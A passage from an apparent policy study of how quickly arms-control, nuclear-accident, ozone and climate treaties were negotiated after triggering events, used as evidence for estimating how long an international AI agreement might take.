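Negotiators needed two kinds of inspection. Inspectors would make routine visits to check that ordinary chemical factories were not making weapons. A *challenge inspection* would let any member that suspected a violation at a site in another country send international inspectors there.

Governments disagreed about almost every part of the challenge procedure. Some wanted to give the inspected country only a few hours to prepare, others 72 or 144 hours, and one proposal was for six months. The Americans had discovered during the INF talks that a country that wanted strong verification had to consider that inspectors might visit its own secret sites.

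The chairman's draft of June 1992 combined short deadlines with protection for secrets. A government requesting an inspection could withhold the exact location until 12 hours before the inspectors arrived in the country. The inspected state would normally have up to 48 hours to prepare, or 120 if it needed to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It could also restrict what inspectors saw, but then had to make every reasonable effort to prove its compliance in other ways.

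Negotiators disagreed over who could stop a challenge inspection. One group wanted the treaty's executive council to approve each request by a two-thirds majority, which would have let 14 of its 40 members block an inspection by withholding their votes. The chairman instead had inspections go ahead unless three quarters of the council, or 30 members, voted against them within 12 hours. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so the procedure, on which negotiators spent a great deal of time, may have been useful mainly as a deterrent.

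Factories raised a different problem, because industry uses many chemicals that can also become weapons. Thiodiglycol, for example, is an ingredient of some inks and only one step from mustard gas. Inspecting every chemical plant in the world would have been hopeless, so the negotiators sorted chemicals by risk. Apart from the warfare agents themselves, which had strict rules of their own, there were three groups:

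| Group | Who falls under the rules |
|---|---|
| Chemicals that pose a high risk | Factories that make, process or use them above set amounts |
| Chemicals that pose a lower risk | Factories that make them above set amounts |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Sites that make more than 200 tonnes a year, or more than 30 tonnes of one that contains phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine |

Phosphorus, sulphur and fluorine matter because they are common in nerve agents and mustard gas. Companies would report on whole sites, which saved paperwork. Inspectors would concentrate on individual plants within those sites, which limited what they could learn about a firm's other business. The chairman complained that this seemingly technical distinction had led to "most intractable negotiating problems".

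He had also concluded that negotiators could not predict, even after years of argument, how inspections would work in practice. His draft therefore postponed inspections of the third group until the fourth year after entry into force and let members revise the plan in the third year. The treaty was far more detailed than the NPT, but it too left some verification until later.

### What consensus cost

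The Conference on Disarmament then had 39 members, and its consensus rule let any one of them block the chemical treaty. No member could block the NPT this way, because it went to the General Assembly for a vote. The need to satisfy everyone shaped the chemical treaty's text. At the start of 1992, most delegations preferred an executive council of about 30 members, but competing claims for seats raised the number to 40. The treaty also gave every member state the power to veto formal amendments.

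Some old disputes lasted for decades. During the Vietnam War, American forces used tear gas and herbicides, and communist governments argued at the United Nations that the Geneva Protocol banned both. Negotiators did not come close to consensus on tear gas until the last week before the chairman presented his draft in June 1992, when they agreed to ban it as a method of warfare but let police keep it.

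A late demand could also reopen settled terms. The draft required owners of chemical weapons to destroy them within ten years of the treaty's entry into force. In February 1992 Russia announced that it might not meet this deadline and wanted to convert some weapons factories to civilian use. Russia was one of the two main owners, so ignoring it would have been pointless. The draft allowed a slower start and, in exceptional cases, an extension. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, more than a decade after the original deadline.

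The consensus rule explains only part of this time. A majority vote could not have made Russia destroy its weapons faster, and the Soviet refusal to accept inspectors would have held up the treaty under any procedure. The rule probably slowed the talks most at the end, when many governments could demand concessions in return for their consent.

Its effects were limited because the members asked the chairman, the German ambassador Adolf Ritter von Wagner, to write the final compromise. He recorded what they had agreed and supplied his own solutions where they had not. A government that disliked one clause then had to decide whether to block the whole treaty over it. In August 1992 the American negotiator publicly urged all 39 members to accept the text, as the Los Angeles Times (1992) reported.

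States began signing the convention in Paris on 13 January 1993. The newspaper had expected that entry into force could take up to two years, but it took more than four, until April 1997. The convention now has 193 members, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024). Broad consent may have helped to attract them, but not all of them have complied. Syria used chemical weapons after joining, and other members suspended some of its rights.

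### A biological ban without inspectors

In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons under all circumstances. According to the Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Treaty*, his decision led to the Geneva negotiations that produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and possessing such weapons. States signed it in April 1972, less than two and a half years after his announcement.

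Negotiators finished the 1972 convention quickly largely because they had separated biological weapons from chemical ones. The convention commits its members to continue negotiating a chemical ban, and they needed more than 20 years to sign one. Inspection may explain much of the extra time, but the two kinds of weapons also differed in military importance. Armies held large stocks of chemical weapons and had plans for using them. Nixon had given up biological weapons before the talks produced a treaty, and his military advisers doubted that they were much use. Like the Moscow Treaty of 2002, the convention partly turned one side's existing decision into law.

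The Biological Weapons Convention provides for consultation between members but not for inspections. Verification would have been difficult because a small laboratory can grow dangerous microbes from a tiny sample, and the same equipment can make vaccines. The United States had destroyed its biological weapons by the end of 1975.

The Soviet Union signed the convention but secretly continued to develop biological weapons. In April 1979 an outbreak of anthrax, probably from a military laboratory, killed at least 64 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The cause was disputed for decades. If the convention had given other members a right to inspect, they could at least have demanded access to the laboratory. Wasil and colleagues note that defectors eventually exposed the programme, which the convention's procedures had failed to detect.

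### Promising first and verifying later

Members of the non-proliferation treaty (NPT) and the biological convention made their promises before the details of inspection were settled, but only the NPT obliged its members to accept inspection. It named an organisation that already had inspectors and set a deadline for safeguards agreements. The committee of 1970 could therefore work from an existing legal duty, and any government that refused safeguards altogether would have broken the treaty. Members of the biological convention had made no such commitment, and a later attempt to add verification failed. A treaty negotiated quickly can leave the details of inspection for later, but it needs to settle whether there will be inspections.

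Waiting can also leave a country with less to bargain with. While the United States still had biological weapons, it could in principle have offered to destroy them in return for inspections in the Soviet Union. Once it had destroyed them and both countries had signed the ban, it could no longer make that offer. Moscow would probably have refused anyway, given how firmly it opposed inspectors in 1972. The risk is greatest when one side would stop anyway and the other would cheat, because the honest side gives up its weapons and learns little about its rival.

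The chemical negotiators avoided that risk by settling inspection first, but the world had no comprehensive ban on making chemical weapons while they negotiated. Such a delay can be dangerous, since Iraq made and used its gas during those years. A quick ban without inspections might not have stopped Iraq, which was already violating the 1925 protocol's ban on use.

Signing the NPT early saved time, but less than the signing date suggests, because the model safeguards agreement came two years and eight months later, nearly six and a half years after the Chinese test. Individual countries then had to bring their own agreements into force before the inspections could begin.

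## The nuclear accident conventions after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl nuclear power plant in Soviet Ukraine. Exactly five months later, member states of the IAEA adopted two treaties and began to sign them. This was faster than the agreement on a hotline after the Cuban crisis. The Early Notification Convention obliges a country to warn others of a nuclear accident whose radiation may reach them. The Assistance Convention sets terms for requesting and giving help. A third treaty, the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers how states regulate their reactors, took more than eight years.

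| Treaty | Clock starts | Date | Time to signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification and assistance | Three Mile Island accident, United States | March 1979 | Nearly 7 years 6 months |
| Notification and assistance | Three governments propose a convention | February 1982 | 4 years 7 months |
| Notification and assistance | Chernobyl | April 1986 | 5 months |
| Notification and assistance | IAEA board orders drafts | May 1986 | 4 months |
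| Nuclear safety | Chernobyl | April 1986 | Nearly 8 years 5 months |
| Nuclear safety | IAEA members ask for an outline | September 1991 | 3 years |

### Five months from accident to signature

In early May the radioactive cloud reached Belgium, 2,000 kilometres from the plant. A Belgian delegate later told the IAEA that his government had identified three problems: countries had no organised way to exchange information, cooperated too little on standards for contaminated food, and lacked common safety criteria for nuclear plants. The notification convention dealt with the first.

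The IAEA's governing board met in special session on 21 May. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1986), it asked for a group of government experts to draft two agreements urgently, taking account of guidelines the agency had issued in 1984 and 1985. On 13 June the board requested a special session of the General Conference, in which all members take part (IAEA, *Provisional Agenda*, 1986). The rules required such a session to convene within 90 days, but this one opened on 24 September, about two weeks late, and the delegates suspended the rule.

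Experts from 62 countries met in July and August and agreed on both texts by consensus. Watanabe's *Multilateral conventions* gives the length of the meeting as five weeks, but the IAEA's director general, Hans Blix, told the UN General Assembly that it lasted four. The General Conference adopted the texts on 26 September and opened them for signature in Vienna the same day.

The notification convention could enter into force almost at once because it needed the consent of only three states. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), a state could consent by signing, without ratification. Three states consented on the first day, so the convention entered into force on 27 October, according to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986). The Assistance Convention followed in February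 1987.

The notification convention took effect quickly because it needed only three states to join, but a duty to warn does little good until the countries with reactors accept it. Many of them did so over the following years. The notification convention now has 136 parties and the Assistance Convention 131, including a few international organisations.

### Why four or five weeks of drafting were enough

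The experts already had much of the text. The IAEA's *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985) had recommended that neighbouring countries report an accident if radioactive material had crossed or might cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance". The convention uses almost the same test. Both texts also list what to report, including the nature of the accident, the characteristics of the release, the weather, and any measures to protect people near the plant.

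The guidelines were meant for neighbouring countries, but the experts made the convention cover any country the radiation may reach. They also dropped the guidelines' request that recipients keep the information confidential. Under the convention, recipients can use it freely unless the sender provides it in confidence.

For the second treaty, the experts could draw on the IAEA's *Guidelines for Mutual Emergency Assistance Arrangements* (1984), which put the requesting country in overall charge of the operation on its territory, protected the helpers from legal claims, and exempted their equipment from taxes. The convention has similar provisions on all three points but treats costs differently. The guidelines expected the country receiving help to pay for it unless the two sides agreed otherwise. Berthold Moser, a lawyer whose 1989 analysis appears in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's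 *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), reads the convention as making help free unless the two sides agree on payment.

Both treaties also required little of their members. No government had to change how it ran its reactors or admit inspectors. The notification convention sets no radiation level above which a country must give warning, so the country where the accident happened is the first to judge whether it could matter abroad. Under the Assistance Convention, a country that receives a request must reply promptly but can say it is unable to help. Members can also opt out of having disputes sent to compulsory arbitration or the International Court of Justice. Like the AI incident channel that the United States and China announced in 2026, the conventions mainly cover communication when something goes wrong.

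Verification was easier for the same reason as in the 1963 test ban. If an accident sends enough radiation across a border to threaten people, the country receiving it can detect it with its own instruments. A government that tries to hide such an accident therefore has a good chance of being found out, though perhaps too late for its neighbours to take precautions.

In a 1982 IAEA survey, 44 of 56 countries said they might need outside assistance after a major radiation accident, according to the audit office of the US Congress (GAO 1985).

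The negotiators avoided a dispute over nuclear weapons by leaving them out of the duty to notify. That duty covers military and civilian reactors, but for accidents with weapons or weapons tests the convention says only that states "may notify" others. India complained about the omission when it signed. Moser calls it regrettable and attributes it to the nuclear powers' unwillingness to accept international rules for their military activities. France had already made a similar exception in agreements with Switzerland in 1979 and West Germany in 1981. Those agreements covered any event whose radiation might cross the border but exempted information kept secret for military reasons, according to the IAEA Bulletin.

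The Soviet Union supported an international response. An IAEA document dated 20 May 1986, the day before the board met, contains a statement in which Mikhail Gorbachev called for an international regime for the safe development of nuclear energy. Judging from the circumstances, he may well have wanted to repair his country's standing, and Moscow would have found it awkward to oppose a duty to warn others so soon after Chernobyl. However, Soviet experts had also taken part in IAEA meetings on accident response in 1982 and 1984, when Moscow had no such motive.

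As with the non-proliferation treaty, some of the practical work came after signature. The legal duties took five months to produce, but the IAEA needed years to build the system for carrying them out. It first published its manual for handling warnings and requests for help in January 1989. Its manual for a worldwide network of emergency teams and equipment dates from 2000, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA.

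### Eight years to a treaty on reactor safety

Belgium's complaint about the lack of common safety criteria took much longer to address. People had suggested a binding treaty on reactor safety since the 1960s, but most governments preferred recommendations. International safety rules had long covered ships and aircraft because they travel between countries, but governments had treated the safety of power plants, which stay in one place, as a national matter. Chernobyl weakened the case for doing so, but the IAEA's members first responded by approving new non-binding standards in 1988.

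In 1990, the European Community's members proposed an international conference on reactor safety. At the conference in September 1991, the German environment minister, Klaus Töpfer, called for a convention, and the IAEA's General Conference asked for an outline the same month. A first group of 36 experts met that December. A larger group of about 100 experts from 45 countries then needed seven meetings over two years to agree on a draft.

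Odette Jankowitsch-Prevor, the group's secretary, describes two camps in a chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA volume. One camp, made up mainly of European countries with few or no nuclear power plants, wanted the treaty to cover research reactors, radioactive waste and the rest of the civilian fuel industry, with detailed standards in annexes or protocols. Some also wanted the IAEA to carry out mandatory safety controls. The other camp, regulators and technical experts from countries with large nuclear industries, wanted a short treaty of general principles that applied only to power plants.

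The countries with reactors got most of what they wanted. The IAEA's staff had suggested a framework convention to which members could add protocols, but the experts chose a single text without protocols. In return, governments promised in the preamble to work promptly on a separate waste treaty, which they adopted in 1997.

Negotiators also disagreed about money. China and many developing countries thought the treaty should provide for technical help with reactor safety. Major Western countries did not want to be obliged to give it, partly because they feared having to help countries that had made no binding promise to stay out of the nuclear arms race. The final text lists technical cooperation among the treaty's aims but creates no separate duty to provide it.

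Delegates from 84 countries adopted the Convention on Nuclear Safety without a vote on 17 June 1994, and it opened for signature that September. It needed 22 ratifications to enter into force, including 17 from countries with at least one reactor that had operated, and did so in October 1996. According to Jankowitsch-Prevor, the threshold was higher because the drafters wanted about half of the 32 countries with nuclear power to join before the treaty took effect.

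The convention is legally binding but leaves governments considerable freedom in how they meet its requirements. They must have safety laws, a licensing system and a regulator whose work is effectively separate from the promotion of nuclear energy. The licence holder has the main responsibility for safety. Radiation doses must be "as low as reasonably achievable" and below limits that each country sets.

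Under the strongest clause, which covers existing reactors, a government that cannot make the necessary improvements to an unsafe plant should carry out plans to close it as soon as practically possible. But in deciding the timing, the government can consider the country's energy needs and the social, environmental and economic effects of closure. Jankowitsch-Prevor says the clause was clearly directed at plants in central Europe and the former Soviet Union that did not meet the new requirements. A government that depended on such a plant for electricity could sign the treaty and still argue that it needed more time.

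The drafters had trouble finding a way to check compliance while keeping safety a national responsibility. They settled on peer review. Each member must report on its own safety measures at least every three years, attend a meeting and answer questions from the others. The convention sets no penalties for a country that falls short. The drafters called it an "incentive convention" because it relies on the members' shared interest in avoiding accidents and on pressure from other nuclear regulators.

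Three IAEA lawyers say in the 2006 volume that early pessimism about these reviews proved unfounded. They point out that about three times as many delegates attended the second meeting in 2002 as the first in 1999, and that many governments had begun to publish their reports. The 2005 meeting concluded that every member present was complying. That may show that safety had improved, or that the requirements are loose enough for almost any government to meet.

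Drafting took only about two and a half of the eight years after Chernobyl. Governments did not start negotiating a treaty on reactor safety until more than five years after the accident. The timing also makes it doubtful that Chernobyl triggered this treaty. The Western proposal came just as communist rule was ending in Eastern Europe, and the clause on existing reactors suggests that fear of the plants there mattered at least as much as the memory of the accident.

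Agreement on compensation for victims took even longer. Norbert Pelzer, another contributor to the volume, notes that the two existing treaties on nuclear liability were useless after Chernobyl because the Soviet Union had joined neither. Governments adopted a protocol linking the two treaties in 1988, but they did not finish revising one until 1997 and the other until 2004. Rules that might cost governments or their nuclear industries a great deal of money were much harder to agree on than rules requiring governments to notify each other of an accident.

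### Three Mile Island and Fukushima

The guidelines that the experts drew on in 1986 grew out of an earlier accident, the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Unlike Chernobyl, it did not cause widespread contamination of foreign territory. That June the IAEA's board added mutual emergency assistance and exchanges of safety information to the agency's work. The Netherlands, Sweden and the United States later proposed that government representatives prepare a convention, but the resolution that the board adopted on 24 February 1982 asked experts only to study "the most appropriate means" of meeting the need for help.

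The governments thought a binding treaty would be useful, but they expected it to take time and decided to develop non-binding guidelines first. Experts from 22 countries met in April 1983 to work on the guidelines for assistance, and experts from 19 countries met in May 1984 to work on those for notification.

The Chernobyl conventions are some of the clearest evidence that alarm can speed up an agreement. The IAEA had issued recommendations on the same subject before the accident, and within months of it the agency produced treaties that used much of the same wording. Hungary's delegate told the agency in September 1986 that it was sad that the world had needed a major accident to reach a consensus, but that the experts had set aside their differences when the situation demanded it.

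The same history makes the five months less useful for prediction. Without Three Mile Island, the experts of 1986 would have had no recent guidelines to work from. Guest estimates that an AI agreement would take four years, and half the weight in that estimate comes from data measured from the first written proposal. If the 1982 request counts as one, these conventions took 4 years 7 months, slightly longer than his estimate.

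Unlike Chernobyl, the accident at Fukushima, Japan, in March 2011 did not lead to a new convention. A proposal to amend the Convention on Nuclear Safety ended in 2015 with a non-binding declaration. According to the IAEA's *International legal framework for nuclear safety*, governments strengthened the existing system through better peer reviews and practical arrangements for emergencies.

No stronger treaty followed the Fukushima accident in 2011, partly because governments already had treaties to use. Andrea Gioia, a senior legal officer at the IAEA, points out that few treaties on peaceful nuclear energy existed under the agency's auspices in 1986. By 2011, countries had accepted the duty to give warning of accidents and general duties on reactor safety. A stronger treaty would have had to regulate more of how they designed and upgraded their plants. Countries with large nuclear industries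 had resisted detailed rules on this in the early 1990s, and they were still unwilling to accept them after Fukushima.

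## The ozone treaties

The danger behind the ozone treaties was only a prediction for many years, whereas Chernobyl's fallout had already crossed borders when governments began drafting the accident conventions. A layer of ozone gas high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans, refrigerators and plastic foam. They argued that CFCs drift up to the ozone layer and break apart there, releasing chlorine that destroys ozone.

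Governments responded with two treaties. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 is a framework convention that set no limits on CFCs. States adopted and began to sign the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It required them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century.

| Clock starts | Date | Time to signature in Montreal |
|---|---|---|
| Molina and Rowland's paper | June 1974 | Nearly 13 years 3 months |
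| Talks on a convention | January 1982 | Nearly 5 years 8 months |
| Vienna Convention | March 1985 | Nearly 2 years 6 months |
| Report of the Antarctic ozone hole | May 1985 | 2 years 4 months |
| Formal talks on the protocol | December 1986 | 9½ months |

The 1974 paper is a weak trigger because it convinced few governments that the danger was urgent. The ozone hole is the usual choice, though it is doubtful that it caused the treaty. If it did, 28 months was fast for a treaty that restricted a worldwide industry.

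### Eleven years to a treaty without limits

The United States was one of the few countries to act early. In 1977 Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance that might "reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and so endanger health, without waiting for proof. The next year the government banned CFCs in most spray cans. Canada, Sweden and Norway adopted similar bans.

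International talks opened in Stockholm in January 1982 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). Finland, Norway and Sweden brought a draft convention, and by October 1983 they had also proposed specific controls on CFCs. According to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1985), experts from 50 states attended at least one of the seven meetings held over three years. They agreed on most of the convention but not on the controls.

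Canada, the United States and four other countries proposed a choice of measures that, their critics said, amounted to banning CFCs in spray cans. The European Economic Community, forerunner of the European Union, proposed a cap on each country's capacity to produce CFCs. Each proposal would have required little change from its sponsors, because the North Americans had already given up most CFC sprays and European factories could produce far more than they were selling.

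Each side was right about the weakness of the other's plan. UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, pointed out that CFC use in sprays had fallen by 51 percent since 1976 but other uses had grown by 36 percent, so a ban on sprays would not hold emissions down for long. A cap on capacity would take years to have any effect. For example, if capacity were 30 percent above production and production grew by 3 percent a year, manufacturers would take about nine years to reach the cap.

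In March 1985 the delegates in Vienna adopted the convention without a protocol. The convention committed states to cooperate on research, exchange information and take "appropriate measures" against harm to the ozone layer. In a separate resolution, printed with UNEP's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), the delegates asked UNEP to continue work on CFC controls and authorised a conference to adopt a protocol, "if possible in 1987". British scientists announced the ozone hole two months after the Vienna meeting.

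### The formal talks on CFC limits

When formal talks on a protocol opened in Geneva on 1 December 1986, only seven countries had ratified the Vienna Convention. It was still not in force the following March, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1987). The convention still helped in practical ways, because governments already had a negotiating group, a target date and a text in its fifth revision, and had spent part of 1986 comparing methods of control at UNEP workshops.

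UNEP's *Draft Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records opening positions already much stronger than those of January 1985. The United States wanted a freeze followed by cuts of perhaps 95 percent. The Community suggested freezing production of the two main CFCs, possibly at 1986 levels, and reviewing the science before deciding on further measures. Canada proposed a global limit on emissions, divided among countries by a formula weighted 75 percent by national product and 25 percent by population. An expert from a developing country objected that this formula discriminated against low-income countries.

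Delegates also had to decide what to limit. The Community preferred to limit production, because a few factories are easier to monitor than millions of refrigerators. Countries that imported CFCs feared that a freeze on production would give existing producers a permanent monopoly. The final text limits both production and "consumption", which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. A country that makes 100,000 tonnes, exports 30,000 and imports 10,000 therefore consumes 80,000. Governments could calculate consumption from factory and customs records, so the protocol needed no foreign inspectors.

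By April 1987 the Community had accepted an automatic cut of 20 percent after the freeze. UNEP's *Report of the Ad Hoc Working Group* (1987) records that the Community called this the strictest control that enough countries would accept. Five months later it agreed to a 50 percent cut. The final conference in Montreal lasted three days, and 55 states took part.

UNEP's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) required countries to freeze their consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it by 20 percent from mid-1993 and by half from mid-1998. For halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, it required only a freeze from 1992. Developing countries that used little of either could delay the controls for ten years. The protocol entered into force on 1 January 1989.

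### What the ozone hole did

British scientists measured ozone over Halley Bay in Antarctica and found that early-spring levels were about 40 percent lower than in the 1960s. No model had predicted such a loss. *Healing the ozone layer through diplomacy* (International Institute for Sustainable Development, 2021) gives the popular account of what followed, in which leaders coordinate action once the public learns of the hole.

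Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) that most scientists at the time of the talks considered the Antarctic ozone hole an anomaly that did not fit the theory of ozone depletion and might have had a natural cause. Outside Antarctica, thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrialised countries live. An expedition was investigating the hole while delegates were finishing the protocol, and it announced its first results about two weeks after they signed.

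The ozone hole did come up in the talks, although some negotiators have said it was kept out altogether. At the opening session, UNEP's deputy director mentioned it when he urged governments to act early, and Argentina's delegate expressed concern about ozone loss so close to his country. But when Tolba pressed for deep cuts in April 1987, he relied on computer models. European and American delegates had left the previous session with quite different predictions, so UNEP had brought the modellers together in Würzburg, West Germany, to run the same nine scenarios. Their results were very similar. They predicted that a true worldwide freeze on CFCs would keep ozone loss below 2 percent until 2050. Tolba told delegates that they could no longer use scientific disagreement as a reason to oppose controls.

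Delegations had good reason to argue from the models rather than the ozone hole. The hole was frightening, but relying on it would have invited an argument about its cause that nobody could yet settle. Benedick insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, because doing so would give opponents an easy target.

The schedule is further evidence against the popular account, since governments were aiming for a protocol in 1987 before they knew about the hole. The hole could still have affected the terms. In January 1985 neither side had proposed a cut as deep as 50 percent, but governments became more ambitious over the next two years. The hole attracted public attention in that period, but governments were also influenced by a major international assessment of the ozone layer by about 150 scientists, renewed growth in CFC production, and a change in American companies' position.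 The hole probably made it harder for governments to leave Montreal without an agreement, but its separate effect cannot be measured. The 28 months are therefore weak evidence of how quickly a scientific alarm leads to a treaty.

### Why the producers accepted limits

A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so an agreement among a few governments could cover most of the supply, but those companies also had a lot of influence. Benedick blamed the Community's resistance on Imperial Chemical Industries in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany. Company executives sat on official delegations, and the Americans once came across a Community negotiating instruction on Atochem's letterhead. He also said that in 1985 the British government stopped funding the Antarctic team that had found the hole, for "obvious political motives", and that the American chemical industry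 paid instead. Benedick was the Europeans' opponent in these talks, so his view of their motives calls for some caution.

American companies were the first to support international controls. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, announced that it would accept them. DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, also came out in favour of limits that year. A treaty would create a market for CFC substitutes, which DuPont had worked on in the 1970s but largely dropped by the early 1980s because they cost more than CFCs and would not sell without regulation.

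American producers also had reason to fear that the talks would fail. National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024) uses declassified documents to show that the State Department expected the courts would then force the EPA to impose controls in the United States alone. American companies would have faced restrictions that their European rivals did not. In Fearon's terms, waiting now threatened their interests, though they feared domestic regulation rather than the loss of the ozone layer.

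Countries that stayed out of the treaty would lose trade. In April 1987 the American delegation said it wanted to make staying out unprofitable, and the European Community proposed banning CFC imports from countries that did not sign or carry out the protocol. The final text banned imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of entry into force and restricted exports to those countries from a later date. As more countries joined, a non-member would have fewer places to buy or sell CFCs.

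American pressure nearly collapsed before the final conference. Early in 1987, officials led by Interior Secretary Donald Hodel again questioned the science and opposed any cut beyond 20 percent. Benedick recalled opponents suggesting that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The State Department and the EPA replied that a 20 percent protocol might be worse than none because it would give the false impression that governments had done enough.

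In May, President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical, estimated that a freeze followed by a 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 deaths in the United States, with benefits roughly 100 times the cost. A further cut of 30 percentage points would save another 78,700 lives and also seemed worthwhile. The freeze and first cut, which Hodel's group was prepared to consider, accounted for more than nine tenths of the estimated lives saved, probably because the economists expected CFC use to grow rapidly without controls.

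Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 June, "Right now I don't have the answers." Six days later he approved every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. The National Security Archive calls his change of mind something of a mystery, though the economists' estimates and the secretary of state, George Shultz, must have helped. If Reagan had sided with Hodel, the Community and Japan would have had little reason to go beyond 20 percent, and the treaty reached after 28 months might have been much weaker.

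### From a half to a full ban

The protocol was modest given the danger that scientists later confirmed, but its drafters had made it easy to strengthen. Its preamble named eliminating the chemicals as the ultimate aim. Members had to review the evidence in 1990 and at least every four years after that. They could then tighten the timetable for chemicals already on the list by a two-thirds vote, if the majority also accounted for at least half of all members' consumption of the chemicals. The change would bind every member without new ratifications.

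The drafters also made the second cut automatic unless two thirds of the members, accounting for two thirds of consumption, voted to stop it. The chemical weapons negotiators later used a similar rule for surprise inspections, which go ahead unless a large majority objects.

In March 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs and halons had caused the ozone hole and had already depleted ozone over North America, Europe and other populated parts of the northern hemisphere. The models behind the protocol had not predicted either loss, so they probably underestimated ozone depletion. Within days of the report, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Members agreed in London in June 1990, 27 months after the report, to phase out CFCs by 2000. In 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

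The effect of alarm is clearer in these later decisions than in the original treaty. Governments responded to new evidence, which was no longer seriously disputed, by replacing a 50 percent cut with a complete ban. They could act quickly because the treaty, the review and the voting rule already existed.

The 1990 London meeting also addressed the objection of poorer countries. Early in the talks, an Indian diplomat had told Benedick, "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." India attended the Montreal conference only as an observer. In London, industrialised countries agreed to a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of giving up CFCs. China and India joined the protocol over the next two years.

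The 1963 test ban may have reduced pressure for a stronger treaty, but the weak first agreement on ozone did not, partly because its limits changed what companies wanted. Four months after the Montreal conference, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes. AT&T found that it could clean circuit boards with a substance made from citrus fruit. Companies that had invested in substitutes stood to gain from tighter limits on CFCs, whereas the test ban had left weapons laboratories with a programme of underground tests to defend.

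### The same design for climate

Governments tried to repeat this success with climate change. In the summer of 1987, Benedick had recommended that they set up an international scientific body on climate like the ones for ozone, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change followed in 1988. That June, during a very hot US summer, the NASA scientist James Hansen told a Senate committee that human activity was already warming the planet. A conference in Toronto the same month called for a 20 percent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005.

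| Climate treaty | Adopted | Time from June 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| Framework convention | May 1992 | 3 years 11 months |
| Kyoto Protocol | December 1997 | 9 years 6 months |
| Paris Agreement | December 2015 | 27 years 6 months |

Formal talks on a climate framework convention opened in February 1991, and delegates adopted the text 15 months later. Climate went from public alarm to a framework convention much faster than ozone had. But climate negotiators then took more than five and a half years to agree on binding cuts, compared with two and a half for ozone, and the climate cuts never covered most of the world's emissions.

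Kyoto required industrialised countries as a group to reduce their emissions to about 5 percent below 1990 levels by 2008–2012, but set no limits for developing countries. Five months before the conference, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 against any agreement that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The United States signed Kyoto but never ratified it, and the protocol entered into force only in 2005. Montreal had also set easier terms for poorer countries, but it delayed their obligations instead of exempting them.

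In its introduction to the recollections of a negotiator who worked on both ozone and climate, ADST, an American archive of diplomats' oral histories, credits the ozone agreement to fair burden-sharing and the involvement of industry. Oil and coal companies also followed the climate talks closely as observers and lobbied hard at home, although ADST says that only governments took part. The more important difference is that DuPont could replace one chemical with another and keep many of its customers, while a coal company had no substitute product that would preserve its business.

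CFCs also made up a small part of the economy, while fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy. The American study of ozone controls found enormous benefits even when it counted only American lives. Few governments in the 1990s believed that deep cuts in fossil fuels would bring their own countries comparable benefits, and each could hope to benefit from other countries' cuts without making its own. Kyoto had no trade restrictions like Montreal's to discourage this, and such restrictions would have been much harder to write because almost every traded product takes energy to make.

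Benedick partly blamed environmental groups. He thought they had exaggerated the danger after the summer of 1988, provoking a backlash from industry and leaving the public indifferent when the worst predictions did not soon come true. That may have lost some support, but fossil fuels would have been just as expensive to replace if the groups had used more careful language.

The climate negotiators also lacked Montreal's procedure for tightening limits. Members of the framework convention never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions, so they work by consensus. New targets under Kyoto required an amendment, which countries then had to ratify. Governments tried to agree on a successor to Kyoto in Copenhagen in 2009, but produced only a short political accord that the conference did not formally adopt. For Paris, they stopped negotiating one another's limits. Each country sets its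 own target, and the treaty requires it to report on its progress and to submit a new target every five years, but not to meet the target.

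## Triggers followed by a late treaty or none

Climate negotiators produced treaties, but after some other triggers, governments talked for years and signed nothing, or agreed on a text that is not yet open for signature.

### The atomic bomb and the Baruch Plan

Some American officials worried about an atomic arms race before anyone had exploded a bomb. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw the country's wartime research, warned that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. They thought only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect the United States from the bigger bombs to come.

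Governments moved fast after Hiroshima. In January 1946, less than six months after the bombing, the UN General Assembly created an Atomic Energy Commission in its first resolution. The same month, the American secretary of state, James Byrnes, asked his deputy, Dean Acheson, to lead a committee on atomic policy. The committee's consultants, led by the public official David Lilienthal, wrote what is now called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer supplied its central idea.

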